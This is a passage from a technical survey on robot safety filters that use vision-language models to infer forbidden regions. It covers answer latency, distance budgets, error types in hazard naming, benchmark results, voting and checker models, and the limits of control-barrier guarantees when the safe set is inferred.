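CORE's two failures of context in simulation were partly due to timing. The VLM missed the relevant constraints at key moments, and its later, correct answers came too late to prevent the unsafe behaviour. A faster model might have corrected the same mistakes in time.

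### A distance budget

To map a stationary hazard in time, the robot needs a minimum recognition range R:

R ≥ v(t_wait + t_answer + t_ground) + v²/(2a) + b

Here v is the robot's speed, a is its braking deceleration, and b is the buffer required for the hazard. The answer time t_answer is the time from when the camera takes the image to when the answer arrives, and t_ground is the time to turn that answer into a region. The waiting time t_wait is included because the hazard may come into view just after the software has sent an image. If the software sends the next image only when the previous answer arrives, t_wait can be as long as t_answer.

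A robot moving at 0.5 m/s covers about 2 m in the 4.1 s that Gemma 3 27B needed in a comparison of models for CORE, and about 13 m in the 26.6 s that Qwen3-VL 30B needed. The last column of the table includes the longest wait, 0.125 m for braking at 1 m/s², and a 0.5 m buffer, but no time for grounding.

| Model | Answer time | Distance during one answer | Range needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
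| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one score only | 0.158 s | 0.08 m | 0.8 m |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.2 s | 1.1 m | 2.8 m |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.1 s | 2.1 m | 4.7 m |
| Llava 34B | 6.0 s | 3.0 m | 6.6 m |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 26.6 s | 13.3 m | 27.2 m |

CORE discards depth measurements beyond 7 m, so Qwen3-VL 30B is far too slow at this speed, even without the wait. Llava 34B is barely fast enough, because grounding takes another 0.75 s on average, during which the robot travels about 0.4 m. Gemma 3 27B is fast enough, provided it recognises the hazard in the first image sent after the hazard comes within range.

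The budget also limits the robot's speed. With Gemma 3 27B and a range of 7 m, the robot could drive at up to 0.76 m/s, again ignoring grounding. If hazards behind a corner first come into view at 2 m, the limit drops to 0.18 m/s. Moving hazards are a much worse problem, because a person walking towards the robot at 1 m/s covers 8.2 m during the wait and the answer. A filter with such a slow model therefore needs a faster detector to track people.

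CORE also ignores depth measurements closer than 3 m. Reasoning, grounding and enforcement take about 5.2 s in total. If the camera takes the last usable image of a sign from 3 m away, a robot moving at CORE's top speed of 0.35 m/s will be 1.2 m from the sign when the new constraint takes effect. At 0.5 m/s, it would be 0.4 m away.

Ravichandran and colleagues do a similar calculation for their probabilistic guarantee. They assume a 4 m approach at 0.35 m/s, which lasts 11.4 s, and a delay of about 3 s per answer, so the robot gets three observations. With the delays they measured, 4.1 and 4.37 s, it would get only two. If each observation had an independent 75% chance of catching the hazard, the robot would miss it in 1.6% of approaches with three observations and in 6.3% with two. The real difference could be smaller, because a sign that is hard to recognise in one image will often be hard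 to recognise in the next.

### Why answer times differ so much

The fast score in the table comes from Chen and Chandra's AlphaAdj, which reads a single number from the VLM's digit probabilities. CORE's VLM has to generate a justification, a list of object classes and two lists of predicates, token by token. When Ravichandran and colleagues removed the written reasoning, answer time fell from 4.1 to 2.8 s, but so did accuracy. Qwen3-VL 30B was slow because it also reasons at length before it answers.

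The vision-language model's short answer limits what the filter can do. A score between 0 and 1 can change how cautiously a robot approaches an obstacle already represented in the filter, but it can't add a forbidden region around a wet-floor sign.

These times also depend on the hardware. Ravichandran and colleagues ran the models on an Nvidia L40, a server graphics processor, after compressing them to four bits per parameter. Gemma 3 27B still needed 20.4 GB of memory, close to the limit of many computers that fit on a robot. A smaller onboard processor would probably take longer, while a remote server adds network delays and the risk of losing the connection.

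Earlier navigation systems had similar delays. Chen and Chandra list reported delays of 1.75 s for VLM-Social-Nav, which uses a VLM to score how socially acceptable a motion is, and 9.07 s for VLM-Nav. Both systems wait for the VLM before making a decision.

For a robot arm at a table, waiting is often the simplest solution. The arm can pick up the mug and hold still until the rules arrive, so a 4 s answer only delays the task. This doesn't work for a hazard that appears while the arm is moving.

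### Asynchronous queries

A mobile robot would make little progress if it stopped for every answer, so both CORE and AlphaAdj query the VLM in the background. AlphaAdj's filter runs at 60 Hz and sends a camera image every fifth step. While the VLM processes an image, the filter keeps using the last accepted score. Each score is about ten control steps old when it arrives. CORE describes a fast inner loop that enforces the current map and a slow outer loop that updates it.

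Running the VLM in the background keeps a slow or failed query from blocking collision avoidance, but the robot still travels 2 m before it can respond to what the VLM detects.

The software also has to account for movement between the time the camera takes an image and the time the VLM answers. If the robot has driven 2 m forward in that time, the software must locate a sign in the image using the robot's earlier position, or it will put the sign's forbidden region 2 m too far ahead. This correction is of little use for a moving person, whose own earlier position is soon out of date. It is better to attach the VLM's label "person" to an object that a fast detector tracks, so that the detector supplies the current position.

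### Margins that grow with age

A correct label can go out of date. Suppose the VLM labels an object on the table as a box, and a second later a hand appears in the same place. If the filter uses that label until the next one arrives, it will keep the arm only as far from the hand as it would from a box. If it treats everything as a hand, the arm may never get past the box.

A margin that depends on the age of the answer lies between these extremes. Let p be the system's belief that the object is a person, and let p₀ be a cautious default. As the answer ages, the belief drifts from its initial value p₁ back to the default:

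p(τ) = p₀ + (p₁ − p₀)e^(−τ/T)

where τ is the age of the answer and T determines how quickly the system stops trusting it. For illustration, take a margin of 5 cm for a box and 30 cm for a person, with values in between for intermediate beliefs. With p₀ = 0.7, T = 1 s and a belief of 0.05 after the answer "box", the margin grows from about 6 cm to 17 cm after one second and 22 cm after 4.1 s.

The growing margin contributes to ∂h/∂t. Right after the answer, it expands at 16 cm/s, so an arm at its edge has to back away at that speed. Since the filter has the formula, it can account for this growth in advance. A new answer still makes the margin jump, but by less. If the VLM reports a person after one second, with a belief of 0.95, the margin increases by 12 cm instead of 23 cm.

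The engineer has to match T to the model's answer time. With T = 1 s and an answer time of 4.1 s, the answers "box" and "person" would produce almost the same margin by the time they arrived, so the VLM would be nearly useless. A longer T preserves the difference, but if a hand replaces the box, the arm stays too close for longer. The formula also shrinks the margin as the answer "person" gets older, whereas a more cautious rule would keep the larger margin until a new answer confirms that the person has gone.

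The age of a model's output should be counted from when the camera takes the image. Chen and Chandra count it from when the score becomes available. This makes little difference in AlphaAdj, where the average delay is 0.158 s and a score expires after 1.8 s. If CORE counted age the same way, an answer would count as new when its image was already more than 4 s old.

For stationary hazards, distance travelled is a better measure than time of whether the VLM's last answer still holds. If the last image showed that the next 7 m are clear and the robot stops after 5 m, it doesn't need a new answer a minute later unless something could have moved into its path. If the VLM fails while the robot is driving, the robot can continue until the checked distance ahead equals its braking distance plus a buffer, and then brake.

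### Remembering objects out of view

When a robot steers around a person, its camera may turn away from them. If the filter used only the latest image, it would become less cautious just as the robot was passing. AlphaAdj therefore links its score to the obstacle with the smallest barrier value. It keeps the score if the camera turns away, and drops it when another obstacle becomes more relevant or the robot has passed. The 1.8 s limit still applies, so the score can expire before the robot finishes a slow pass.

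AlphaAdj can also link a score to the wrong obstacle, because the VLM gives one score for the whole image. If the nearest obstacle is a barrel and a person stands farther away, AlphaAdj assigns that score to the barrel.

CORE's grid has no such time limit. Its point counts can keep the floor around a forklift forbidden long after the forklift has left. If the robot is waiting less than 3 m away, it discards the depth data that would clear that floor, so it may have to back up before it can go forward. A time limit would remove these old constraints, but it would also remove the one around a wet-floor sign that is still there but out of view. A reasonable time limit therefore depends on the object, since a forklift can leave within seconds while a staircase can stay on the map indefinitely.

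### Leaving a region that has just become forbidden

If an update puts the robot inside a forbidden region, the barrier condition requires it to leave. With CORE's α(h) = 0.25h, a robot 0.5 m inside must move outwards at 0.125 m/s or faster. The required speed falls as the robot approaches the edge, so a robot moving at only the required speed takes 9.2 s to get within 5 cm of the edge. A fixed minimum speed of 0.1 m/s would get it out of the region in 5 s.

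Standing still satisfies the condition inside the safe set but not outside it. Ravichandran and colleagues claim that their optimisation always has a solution because the robot can stop, but this holds only if the robot starts safe. Their published formula for the gradient of h also applies only inside the safe set. Outside, its sign has to be reversed, or the filter would drive the robot deeper into the forbidden region.

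Even with the correct sign, the gradient points to the nearest edge, which may not be the best way out. If a robot has just crossed a line of traffic cones, the nearest edge could be on the far side of the closed area. Reversing along its path is often safer, since that path was free of obstacles a few seconds earlier. The filter must keep enforcing collision avoidance during the retreat, because a person may have stepped behind the robot.

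The best response also depends on the rule. A robot too close to a working forklift should leave quickly. A robot already holding a mug above the keyboard should move it aside slowly and keep it upright, since a sudden retreat could cause the spill the rule is meant to prevent. If the new region may be a false detection and stopping is harmless, the robot can stop and query the VLM again, which takes about four more seconds. Otherwise it needs an exit that the engineer or the software has already prepared, because there is no time to query the model for one.

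## Errors in naming hazards and spatial relations

A model that answers in time can still supply the wrong rule. The labels "missed" and "spurious" describe an error's effect on the filter, but to fix the error, an engineer also has to know which step caused it. The table sorts errors by step, with examples that use the mug and the laptop where possible.

| Error | Example | Effect on the filter |
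|---|---|---|
| Hazard not noticed | The model returns no rule for the laptop | Missed constraint |
| Wrong relation | The model returns "under" instead of "above" | Missed constraint above the laptop, spurious one below it |
| Harmless object flagged | The model forbids the space above a closed plastic box | Spurious constraint |
| Wrong object or extent | The software puts the laptop's column over a book, or over half the keyboard | Missed constraint, spurious constraint or both |
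| Inconsistent answers | The model flags the laptop in one query but not in the next | The constraint appears and disappears |
| Malformed output | The model writes a paragraph where the software expects a list | No new constraint |

Software can detect the last two errors without knowing the right answer. A parser rejects malformed output, and repeating a query can expose inconsistent answers. The other four usually produce output that looks just like a correct rule.

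### Accuracy tests in the filter papers

In 2024, Brunke and colleagues tested GPT-4o on a dataset of more than 50 correct constraints, which included objects and scenes not used in their robot experiments. They compared a combined prompt, which requested all the rules for a held object, with separate prompts that each covered one object and one relation.

| GPT-4o, 2024 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
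| Combined prompt | 29% | 78% |
| Separate prompts | 60% | 99% |

Recall is the share of the correct constraints that the model found, and precision is the share of the constraints it listed that were correct. At these rates, for every 100 constraints that should apply, the model misses 22 and adds about 190 incorrect ones with the combined prompt. With separate prompts, it misses one and adds about 66. Splitting the query probably helps because the model has to judge every combination and can't leave one out of a list.

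Precision can be low even if the model rarely makes a mistake, because most combinations are harmless. Suppose ten of the 204 combinations in the team's cluttered scene are dangerous, and the model flags all ten but also wrongly flags 3.4% of the other 194. That adds six or seven spurious constraints and lowers precision to about 60%.

Brunke and colleagues adjusted the final prompt until it was accurate enough on their validation data, and report no separate test set. The figures may therefore overstate how well the prompt works on new objects.

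For CORE, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) compared five open models on 100 images from their own test environments. They scored the predicates for safe and unsafe areas separately and tested Gemma 3 27B with two reduced prompts.

| Model and prompt | Safe areas correct | Unsafe areas correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, full prompt | 91% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 27B, no safety logic | 90% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 27B, no written reasoning | 61% | 77% |
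| Gemma 3 12B, full prompt | 83% | 67% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B, full prompt | 77% | 73% |
| Llava 34B, full prompt | 49% | 56% |
| Llava 13B, full prompt | 0% | 0% |

Errors on safe areas, such as leaving out ON(floor), tend to block the robot, while errors on unsafe areas can leave a hazard unprotected. Removing the written reasoning lowered performance by 30 percentage points on safe areas and 8 on unsafe ones, so the main effect would be to make the robot stop unnecessarily. Removing the "safety logic", which defines the spatial operators and explains when to use them, lowered performance on unsafe areas by 5 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance in a set of 100 images.

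Longer reasoning did not guarantee better answers, since Qwen3-VL 30B reasons at length but did worse than Gemma 3 27B. Llava 13B scored zero because it wrote ordinary prose without the required predicates or JSON structure, so its score doesn't show whether it noticed the hazards.

Forcing a model to use a fixed format prevents this kind of failure, but it can cause others. In 2026, Sosa Guzmán and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro missed far more hazards when it had to choose from a fixed set of safety functions than when it was given an ordinary prompt.

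In 2025, Feng and colleagues tested an easier step, in which users had already identified the hazard and GPT-4o only had to translate their instruction into a record. They gave it 12 instructions five times each. It produced the correct record in 52 of 60 attempts and asked the user for clarification in the other eight, so it never returned a wrong record. This is a good result, but 12 instructions are a small sample. Even if GPT-4o mistranslated a fifth of all possible instructions, a random set of 12 would include none of them about 7% of the time. GPT-4o was also somewhat inconsistent. Eight is not a multiple of five, so it must have translated at least one instruction on some attempts and asked for clarification on others.

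### Choosing from a library of rules

With a library of written rules, software doesn't have to invent a rule for each scene, but it still has to determine which rules apply. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning with an Explicit Constraint Space* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this step on 150 combinations of task and scene, with 93 candidate rules. GPT-5.5 described each image, and a small model then used the description and the task to select rules.

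The simplest method picks the rules whose wording is closest in meaning to the description. It found 24% of the applicable rules, and 26% of its choices were correct. Closeness in meaning is a poor guide because a rule about knives resembles any description that mentions a knife, even if the knife is in a closed drawer. Wu and colleagues trained their own selector on 50 other scenes to predict whether a rule applies. It found 37% of the applicable rules, and 40% of its choices were correct. It chose exactly the right set in 4 of the 150 cases.

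These scores are far below the 99% recall that Brunke and colleagues reported for separate prompts, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Wu and colleagues evaluated a small selector, which never saw the image, on unfamiliar tasks and scenes. Their results still show that writing good rules in advance leaves much of the problem unsolved.

### Hazards taken from injury reports

Each of these teams tested its model on a few dozen rules or scenes it chose itself. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks draw on a wider range of hazards. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) introduced the first version in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They also proposed robot constitutions, sets of written rules that guide a model's decisions. Software can generate these constitutions, adapt them to an environment and amend them.

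*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) followed with ASIMOV-2.0. Its text and video scenarios are based on reports from US hospital emergency departments, such as one about a three-year-old with a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. A third part tests whether models stay within the limits of a particular robot. The scores date from September 2025.

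| Test | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the most likely injury from a written scenario | 319 scenarios | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 each above 90% |
| Judge how a proposed action changes the risk | The same 319 | 74% for the top models |
| Judge how severe an injury would be after the action | The same 319 | 66% for the top models |
| Recognise the risk in a video of 5 to 10 seconds | 287 videos | GPT-5 40% and Claude Opus 4.1 27% below their text scores |
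| Point only to objects that satisfy a robot's limits | 164 pairs of image and rule | Violation rates from 38.6% to 75% across the GPT, Claude and Gemini models tested |

The high scores in the first row are for the easiest part of the problem, because the written scenario already mentions the pill and the correct injury is one of four options. A robot first has to notice the pill in a camera image, so the drop in scores from text to video is more relevant to a safety filter. Smaller models, which are the most likely to run on a robot, also did worse on the text. GPT-5 mini scored 20% lower than GPT-5 at identifying the injury.

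The pointing test comes closest to a filter's task because the model has to connect a rule to places in an image. Under the rule in one example, the robot has a simple clamp and can't lift an object that would rotate out of it. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all chose unsafe places to grip the object. Rules about the shape and type of the gripper caused the most errors.

A correct judgement can also end in a wrong output. One rule prohibited the robot from touching anything hot from friction, and the model was asked to point to the items that met this rule. In its written reasoning, the model correctly identified a glowing, smoking section of rope as the hazard. It then pointed to that section because it had misread the instruction as a request for the items that broke the rule. A filter using this answer would mark the hot rope as safe to touch.

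The benchmark scores don't cover many of the ambiguous situations that a robot would meet in a home, because Jindal and colleagues removed cases on which their human raters disagreed. Gemini 2.5 Pro helped to generate the scenarios and was also one of the models tested, which may have given it an advantage, although people supplied the correct answers. The violation rate measures only how often a model points to forbidden objects, so a model that never pointed to anything would score a perfect 0%, even though it would be useless to a robot.

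### Results from 2026

The models in the September 2025 tests have since had several successors, so those scores do not show what the best models can do in October 2026. Newer results vary widely with the task. GPT-6 missed under 4% of the hazards in Sosa Guzmán and colleagues' scenes, but the best model in Tabbara and colleagues' test, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised only 56% of rule violations. Spotting a violation depends on small differences in position, such as whether a gripper is touching a box or just in front of it. A model may correctly classify a type of contact as dangerous and still fail to detect that it is happening.

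Google DeepMind also added a test of its own in July, ASIMOV-Agentic. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) says it measures whether a model that directs a robot refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and requests human help when uncertain. The announcement gives no scores. Parada calls Gemini Robotics ER 2 the company's safest robotics model on benchmarks of following safety constraints and detecting nearby people, and the model card (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports "significant gains" in these areas. These are the developer's own claims, and without error rates an engineer can't use them to set a safety margin.

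### Wrong relations

A VLM can identify the right object but assign it the wrong spatial relation. If CORE's VLM picks NEAR instead of AROUND for a wet-floor sign, the robot avoids the sign itself but drives through the water beside it. If it picks NEAR instead of BETWEEN for a row of traffic cones, the robot can pass through the gaps. CORE's accuracy scores don't separate wrong relations from overlooked objects, so they don't show how common this error is.

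In Brunke and colleagues' system, which spatial relation is dangerous depends on the object the robot is holding. A lit candle, unlike a cup of water, is dangerous when held below an object such as a balloon. If the LLM reverses the relation for the candle, the filter keeps the candle out of the harmless space above the balloon and lets the flame pass underneath.

"Left" and "right" are also ambiguous because they depend on the viewpoint. Suppose a person sitting opposite a robot says "stay to the left of the laptop". The person's left is the robot's right, so the software could identify the laptop correctly and still forbid the wrong half of the desk. "Above" and "below" are less ambiguous because gravity points the same way for the person and the robot.

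The safest way to reduce these errors is to give the model as little geometry as possible. A VLM or LLM can identify "above" as the dangerous relation between a mug and a laptop. Ordinary software can then compare coordinates to determine exactly whether the mug is above the laptop, provided the coordinates are right. Similarly, a depth camera can measure distance more reliably than a language model can estimate it from an image. Most of the filters described so far divide the work this way, so a model that is bad at estimating distances can still supply a useful rule.

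The vision-language model still sets some distances, because no sensor can measure how much room the user intended. In Feng and colleagues' system, for example, it sets the buffers for vague instructions.

Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports better answers to spatial questions and the highest accuracy on ERQA, a question-answering test for robot reasoning. The designer of a semantic filter needs to know how often a model confuses "above" with "under", and an overall score doesn't show that.

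### Wrong names in 3D maps

The software can still attach a correct rule to the wrong object. *OpenLex3D* (Kassab, Morin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well open-vocabulary 3D maps name their contents, using 23 indoor scenes from three datasets. Four people labelled each object, giving an average of 11 labels per object. Besides correct names, they listed the names of similar-looking things and of pictures printed on the object. The team also recorded which objects were nearby.

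Each method ranked a list of 1,000 to 3,000 names for every part of its map. The scoring gave credit if any of the five highest-ranked names was correct, and otherwise sorted the error by type. The table covers the eight ScanNet++ scenes, which are real rooms recorded with an iPhone. Each method's scores add up to 100%.

| Method, 2025 | Correct name | Printed picture | Look-alike | Neighbouring object | Missing from map | Other wrong name |
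|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptGraphs with CLIP | 26% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 13% | 44% |
| ConceptGraphs with GPT captions | 43% | 1% | 4% | 11% | 13% | 28% |
| HOV-SG | 40% | 2% | 4% | 16% | 8% | 30% |
| OpenMask3D | 27% | 1% | 3% | 29% | 13% | 27% |

ConceptGraphs with GPT captions had the best score for correct names in any of the three datasets, at 47%. In this version, a GPT model describes the object and the software compares the description with the list. CLIP vectors also capture the picture's background, which makes confusion more likely.

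For a safety filter, the type of error matters as much as the number of errors. Mistaking a sofa for an armchair hardly changes what the robot may carry over it, but confusing an object with its neighbour can be much worse. If the cropped picture of a laptop includes the books beside it, or the software merges them into one object, the laptop may be labelled a book and lose the protected column of space above it. OpenMask3D made this error most often in these rooms. It also depends on a segmentation model trained on fixed classes, so it tends to miss unfamiliar objects.

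Brunke and colleagues use ConceptGraphs techniques with CLIP, but the 26% is not an estimate of their system's accuracy. Their system chooses from a much shorter list of names, which is easier, and maps only a table. However, their filter has to rely on the single highest-ranked name, while OpenLex3D accepts a correct name anywhere in the top five.

Kassab and colleagues also tested the reverse task, finding every object that matches a phrase. A filter does something similar when it receives the word "laptop" and has to find the laptop's region. Even when a result needed only 25% intersection over union with the true region to count as correct, the best average precision in the ScanNet++ rooms was 19%. Average precision combines how many of the matches a method finds with how many of its results are correct. Some of the phrases were unusually specific, such as "ironman portrait", so a search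 for "laptop" should be easier. The benchmark also leaves out small parts of objects, such as cupboard handles, so it doesn't show whether these maps could find a stove's control knob.

### Repeated queries and majority votes

Repeating a query and taking the majority answer helps if the model's errors vary from one answer to the next. If a model gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, at random, the majority of five answers is wrong only 0.9% of the time. But if the model always fails on the same 8% of questions and makes random errors only on the rest, the vote removes almost all the random errors and none of the errors on that 8%. On a question the model gets wrong 60% of the time, a majority of five raises the error rate to 68%.

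Brunke and colleagues use majority votes but do not report how much voting improves accuracy. An engineer could measure this by recording how often the answers disagree and how often a unanimous answer is wrong. Agreement alone is weak evidence that an answer is correct, especially if the software always selects the model's most probable next token, because the repeated answers will then be nearly identical.

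A majority vote also treats missed and spurious constraints as equally bad. A more cautious method adds a constraint if any answer includes it. If the model identifies a hazard in 80% of queries and its errors are independent, a majority vote of five misses the hazard 5.8% of the time, compared with 0.03% for the cautious method. But in the scene with 204 combinations, the cautious method would produce about 31 spurious constraints, compared with six or seven from a single round of queries. A majority vote would remove nearly all of them. The cautious method therefore suits a short list of serious hazards better than a search through every object and relation.

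### A second model as a checker

A second model can catch errors that the first one makes consistently. Wu and colleagues use a Safety Inspector, a VLM that receives the task, the original image, the selected rules and the proposed plan. If it rejects the plan, it returns a corrected set of rules and the planner tries again. After three failed inspections, the robot calls for human help. The team fine-tuned three open models for this role and tested them in 2026 on 390 cases from 30 new scenes.

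| Inspector, 2026 | Correct pass or fail decision | Exactly correct repair | Missing rules recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 90.0% | 35.3% | 97.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 96.7% | 49.3% | 97.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 97.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |

Judging a plan was much easier than repairing it, although a repair can differ from the expected one and still be safe. This difference favours a checker that can stop the robot over one that rewrites its rules without review. The most important figure for safety is the share of unsafe plans that the Inspector passes, which overall accuracy does not measure. The largest model made about nine errors in 390 decisions. It would be a far worse safety check if all nine were unsafe plans that it passed than if they were safe plans that it rejected.

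The complete system did less well in a separate test on 50 scenes, which started with an Inspector that had not been fine-tuned and adapted it during the test. In only 16 scenes, the Inspector approved the final plan and a person then confirmed that it was safe and complete. The other 34 scenes include tasks the robot would not have finished as well as unsafe plans, so they can't all be counted as dangerous errors.

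A second model helps less the more often it makes the same mistakes as the first. If the planner misses 10% of hazards and the checker independently misses 10%, together they miss 1%. If the checker misses half of the hazards that the planner missed, together they miss 5%. Different models can make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data, or because their prompts use the same incomplete definition of a hazard.

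Components of a safety filter can also share a wrong input. In Wu and colleagues' system, the rule selector receives GPT-5.5's description instead of the image, so if the description leaves out a pair of scissors, the selector has no basis for choosing a rule about them. The Inspector can still catch the omission because it is a different model and sees the image. But GPT-5.5 also writes the plan and reviews the Inspector's corrections before the system learns from them. If GPT-5.5 doesn't recognise a hazard, it may reject a valid correction.

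Better prompts and training can reduce some consistent errors. Jindal and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on 200 examples in which the model lists every object, marks each one as allowed or forbidden, and only then answers. Like Brunke and colleagues' separate prompts, this procedure makes the model give an answer for every object. The fine-tuned model had a lower violation rate than all the major models tested in September 2025, and fine-tuning halved the length of its written reasoning. The training examples came from the same generation process as the benchmark, so the improvement may be smaller with real cameras. Giving models more time to reason also reduced violations, particularly for small models, but GPT models did not improve consistently when the team raised the reasoning effort from medium to high.

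No prompt or vote among models can supply information that is missing from the input. An image of a closed travel mug doesn't show whether it is full or empty, and a photograph of a dinner table doesn't show which guest is allergic to peanuts. Ten models could all label the scene safe and be wrong for the same reason. To correct the error, the robot would need another source of information, such as the weight of the mug in its gripper or an answer from the guest.

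## What can be guaranteed when the safe set is inferred

A barrier filter's proof shows only that the robot stays within the set the filter enforces, not that the set is right. A guarantee against real harm therefore also needs a bound on how often the inferred set is wrong.

### Wrong sets and failed enforcement

Let S be the true safe set and Ŝ the inferred one. If Ŝ lies entirely within S and the robot stays inside Ŝ, the robot is also inside S. It can therefore leave S only if Ŝ contains states outside S, or if the robot leaves Ŝ. The probability that at least one of two events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

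P(robot leaves S) ≤ P(Ŝ is not contained in S) + P(robot leaves Ŝ)

The filter limits only the probability of leaving the inferred safe set Ŝ. If the robot model is accurate and the optimisation always has a solution, the filter can reduce that probability to zero. The probability that Ŝ is wrong depends on the vision-language model and the perception system, so a better solver or a more cautious α doesn't change it.

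Suppose the model returns no rule for the laptop, so Ŝ includes the air above the keyboard, and an operator steers the full mug across it. The robot then leaves S with probability 1, but a log of the barrier values would show no violation because the probability of leaving Ŝ is 0.

Both sets can change during a task, so the containment has to hold at every moment. The assumption of safe initialisation rules out map updates that would put a stationary robot outside Ŝ.

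The bound is often loose, because a missed constraint does no harm if the robot never goes near the unprotected region. If the laptop's column is missing in 10% of scenes and the mug's path crosses the keyboard in 20% of those, the mug passes over it in 2% of scenes. But a safety filter is supposed to work for any nominal command, including one that would move the mug straight toward the keyboard, so its guarantee can't depend on the path being harmless.

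The bound also covers only safety. If Ŝ contains nothing but the arm's resting position, the robot stays safe and never does any work.

### How missed constraints add up

A scene usually needs more than one rule, and a single missing rule can make Ŝ wrong. If ten constraints matter and the model misses each one independently with probability p, the probability that it misses at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^10

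Brunke and colleagues measured miss rates for GPT-4o of 1% with separate prompts and 22% with a combined prompt. At 1%, about 10% of scenes are missing at least one of the ten constraints. At 22%, about 92% of scenes are missing at least one, and the average scene is missing 2.2.

Small test sets make these figures uncertain. Even if a model found all of 50 test constraints, its true miss rate could be as high as 6%. At that rate, it would have a 46% chance of missing at least one of ten constraints.

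Misses are rarely independent. A dark image, for example, could hide all ten hazards at once. If misses always coincided like this, a 1% miss rate per constraint would affect 1% of scenes. However the misses are correlated, the share of scenes with at least one miss can't exceed the sum of the ten miss rates. To guarantee a share of at most 1% without assuming independence, an engineer therefore needs a miss rate of at most 0.1% per constraint.

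The failure rates of the steps that produce each constraint add up in the same way. If the model omits a rule in 1% of cases, the map has the wrong label for the object in 5%, and the region is too small in 4%, the constraint can fail in up to 10% of cases. Improving the prompt would only reduce the omissions, so it could lower this bound to 9% at best.

Dependence between errors also matters over time. A robot that meets 100 unrelated scenes, each with a 1% chance of a missed constraint, has a 63% chance of at least one miss. But if it works at the same desk for 100 days, it may miss the same laptop every day or never miss it, so a 1% average miss rate across many desks doesn't guarantee a low rate at each desk.

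### Bounded errors in a measured state

Control theorists have a well-developed answer to one kind of perception error. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, consider a robot that estimates its state from a complex measurement such as a camera image. They assume that the barrier function h is correct and that the estimate x̂ differs from the true state by at most ε. The filter then evaluates a stricter condition at the estimate:

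dh/dt − (a + b‖u‖) ≥ −α(h)

The terms a and b are proportional to ε and also depend on how quickly the parts of the original condition change with the state. Since b multiplies the size of the command u, larger commands need a larger margin.

For the gripper that approaches a forbidden region with α(h) = 2h, b is zero and a is 2ε. The speed limit becomes

v ≤ 2(ĥ − ε)

where ĥ is the measured distance. With ε = 5 cm and a measured distance of 20 cm, the gripper may approach at 0.3 m/s instead of 0.4. At a measured distance of 5 cm it has to stop, because it may already be at the boundary. In this example, the method amounts to moving the boundary 5 cm closer.

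Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tested the idea on a real Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle. They drove it at 1 m/s towards a wall of boxes, with a safety limit 2 m from the origin. A camera estimated its position, and they used motion-capture data to choose an error bound of 0.4 m. With the ordinary filter, the vehicle crossed the limit after 6.7 s, although its estimated position stayed within it. With the robust filter, the estimated and actual positions both stayed within the limit.

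As in the mug example, the ordinary filter's own data showed no violation when it failed. But the Segway's error had a known maximum, so a margin could cover it. A 0.4 m margin is acceptable in front of a wall, though it would put most of a desk off limits.

The error bound is an assumption. Dean and colleagues point out that their guarantee requires a limit on the error at every state, while analyses of machine learning usually deal with average errors. In one of their simulations, a model trained on 800 labelled images estimated a Segway's position and tilt. They set the error bound, ε, to 0.2, but the largest error along the robust filter's path was 0.201. The vehicle stayed safe, but the example shows that an error can exceed a bound chosen from data.

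A large enough estimation error can also leave the filter with no safe command. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2026) gives the example of a system that must stay between −1 and 1 and drifts outwards from the centre. The filter has to push the system left if it is near the right edge and right if it is near the left edge. When the estimated position is 0 and the error may exceed about 0.58, no single command is right for every possible position. The paper's method keeps the system inside a smaller set where one command works for all the states it might be in. The paper presents this method for systems with one control input of unlimited strength, which are much simpler than a seven-joint arm.

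*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025), by the same team, constructs robust barriers that don't require knowing the size of the error in advance. This removes a practical obstacle, but the uncertainty the method handles is still in the robot's state.

### Why an unrecognised object is different

A measurement-robust filter could handle a laptop that the map places 5 cm too far to the left if the engineer treats the laptop's position as part of the measured state, sets ε to at least 5 cm, and accepts a wider column.

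If the model never recognises the laptop, the error is in h instead. Every measured position may be correct, but the list of barriers has no entry for the laptop. Suppose the nearest forbidden region on the map is 2 m away while the mug is directly above the keyboard. The filter calculates h = 2 m when the true value is zero or less. Covering this error would require a margin ε of at least 2 m, which would immobilise a tabletop arm.

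A wrong name has the same effect, because there is no small distance between "book" and "laptop" that an engineer could use as a bound.

The method also can't handle some errors that look like position errors, such as when the map places a glass vase at the wall behind it. That error can't be larger than the room, but a margin that large would be useless.

The useful quantity for recognition failures is a probability of detection, which Ravichandran and colleagues use for CORE. They therefore describe their analysis as complementary to measurement-robust barriers.

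### CORE's theorem

The theorem concerns unsafe regions that CORE has not yet detected. Its main ingredient is a detection function m(r), a deliberately low estimate of the probability that a new observation will detect an unsafe region at distance r. Let r be the distance to the nearest undetected one. Ravichandran and colleagues convert it into an inverse distance:

c / (r + ℓ)

The engineer chooses the positive constants c and ℓ. With c = 1 and ℓ = 0.1, the values used in the paper's appendix, the inverse distance is 0.24 at 4 m, 0.91 at 1 m and 10 at the edge of the region. Its expected value rises when the robot drives forward without looking, because the robot may be getting closer to something it has missed. Each new observation lowers the expected value, because a nearby hazard would probably have shown up by now.

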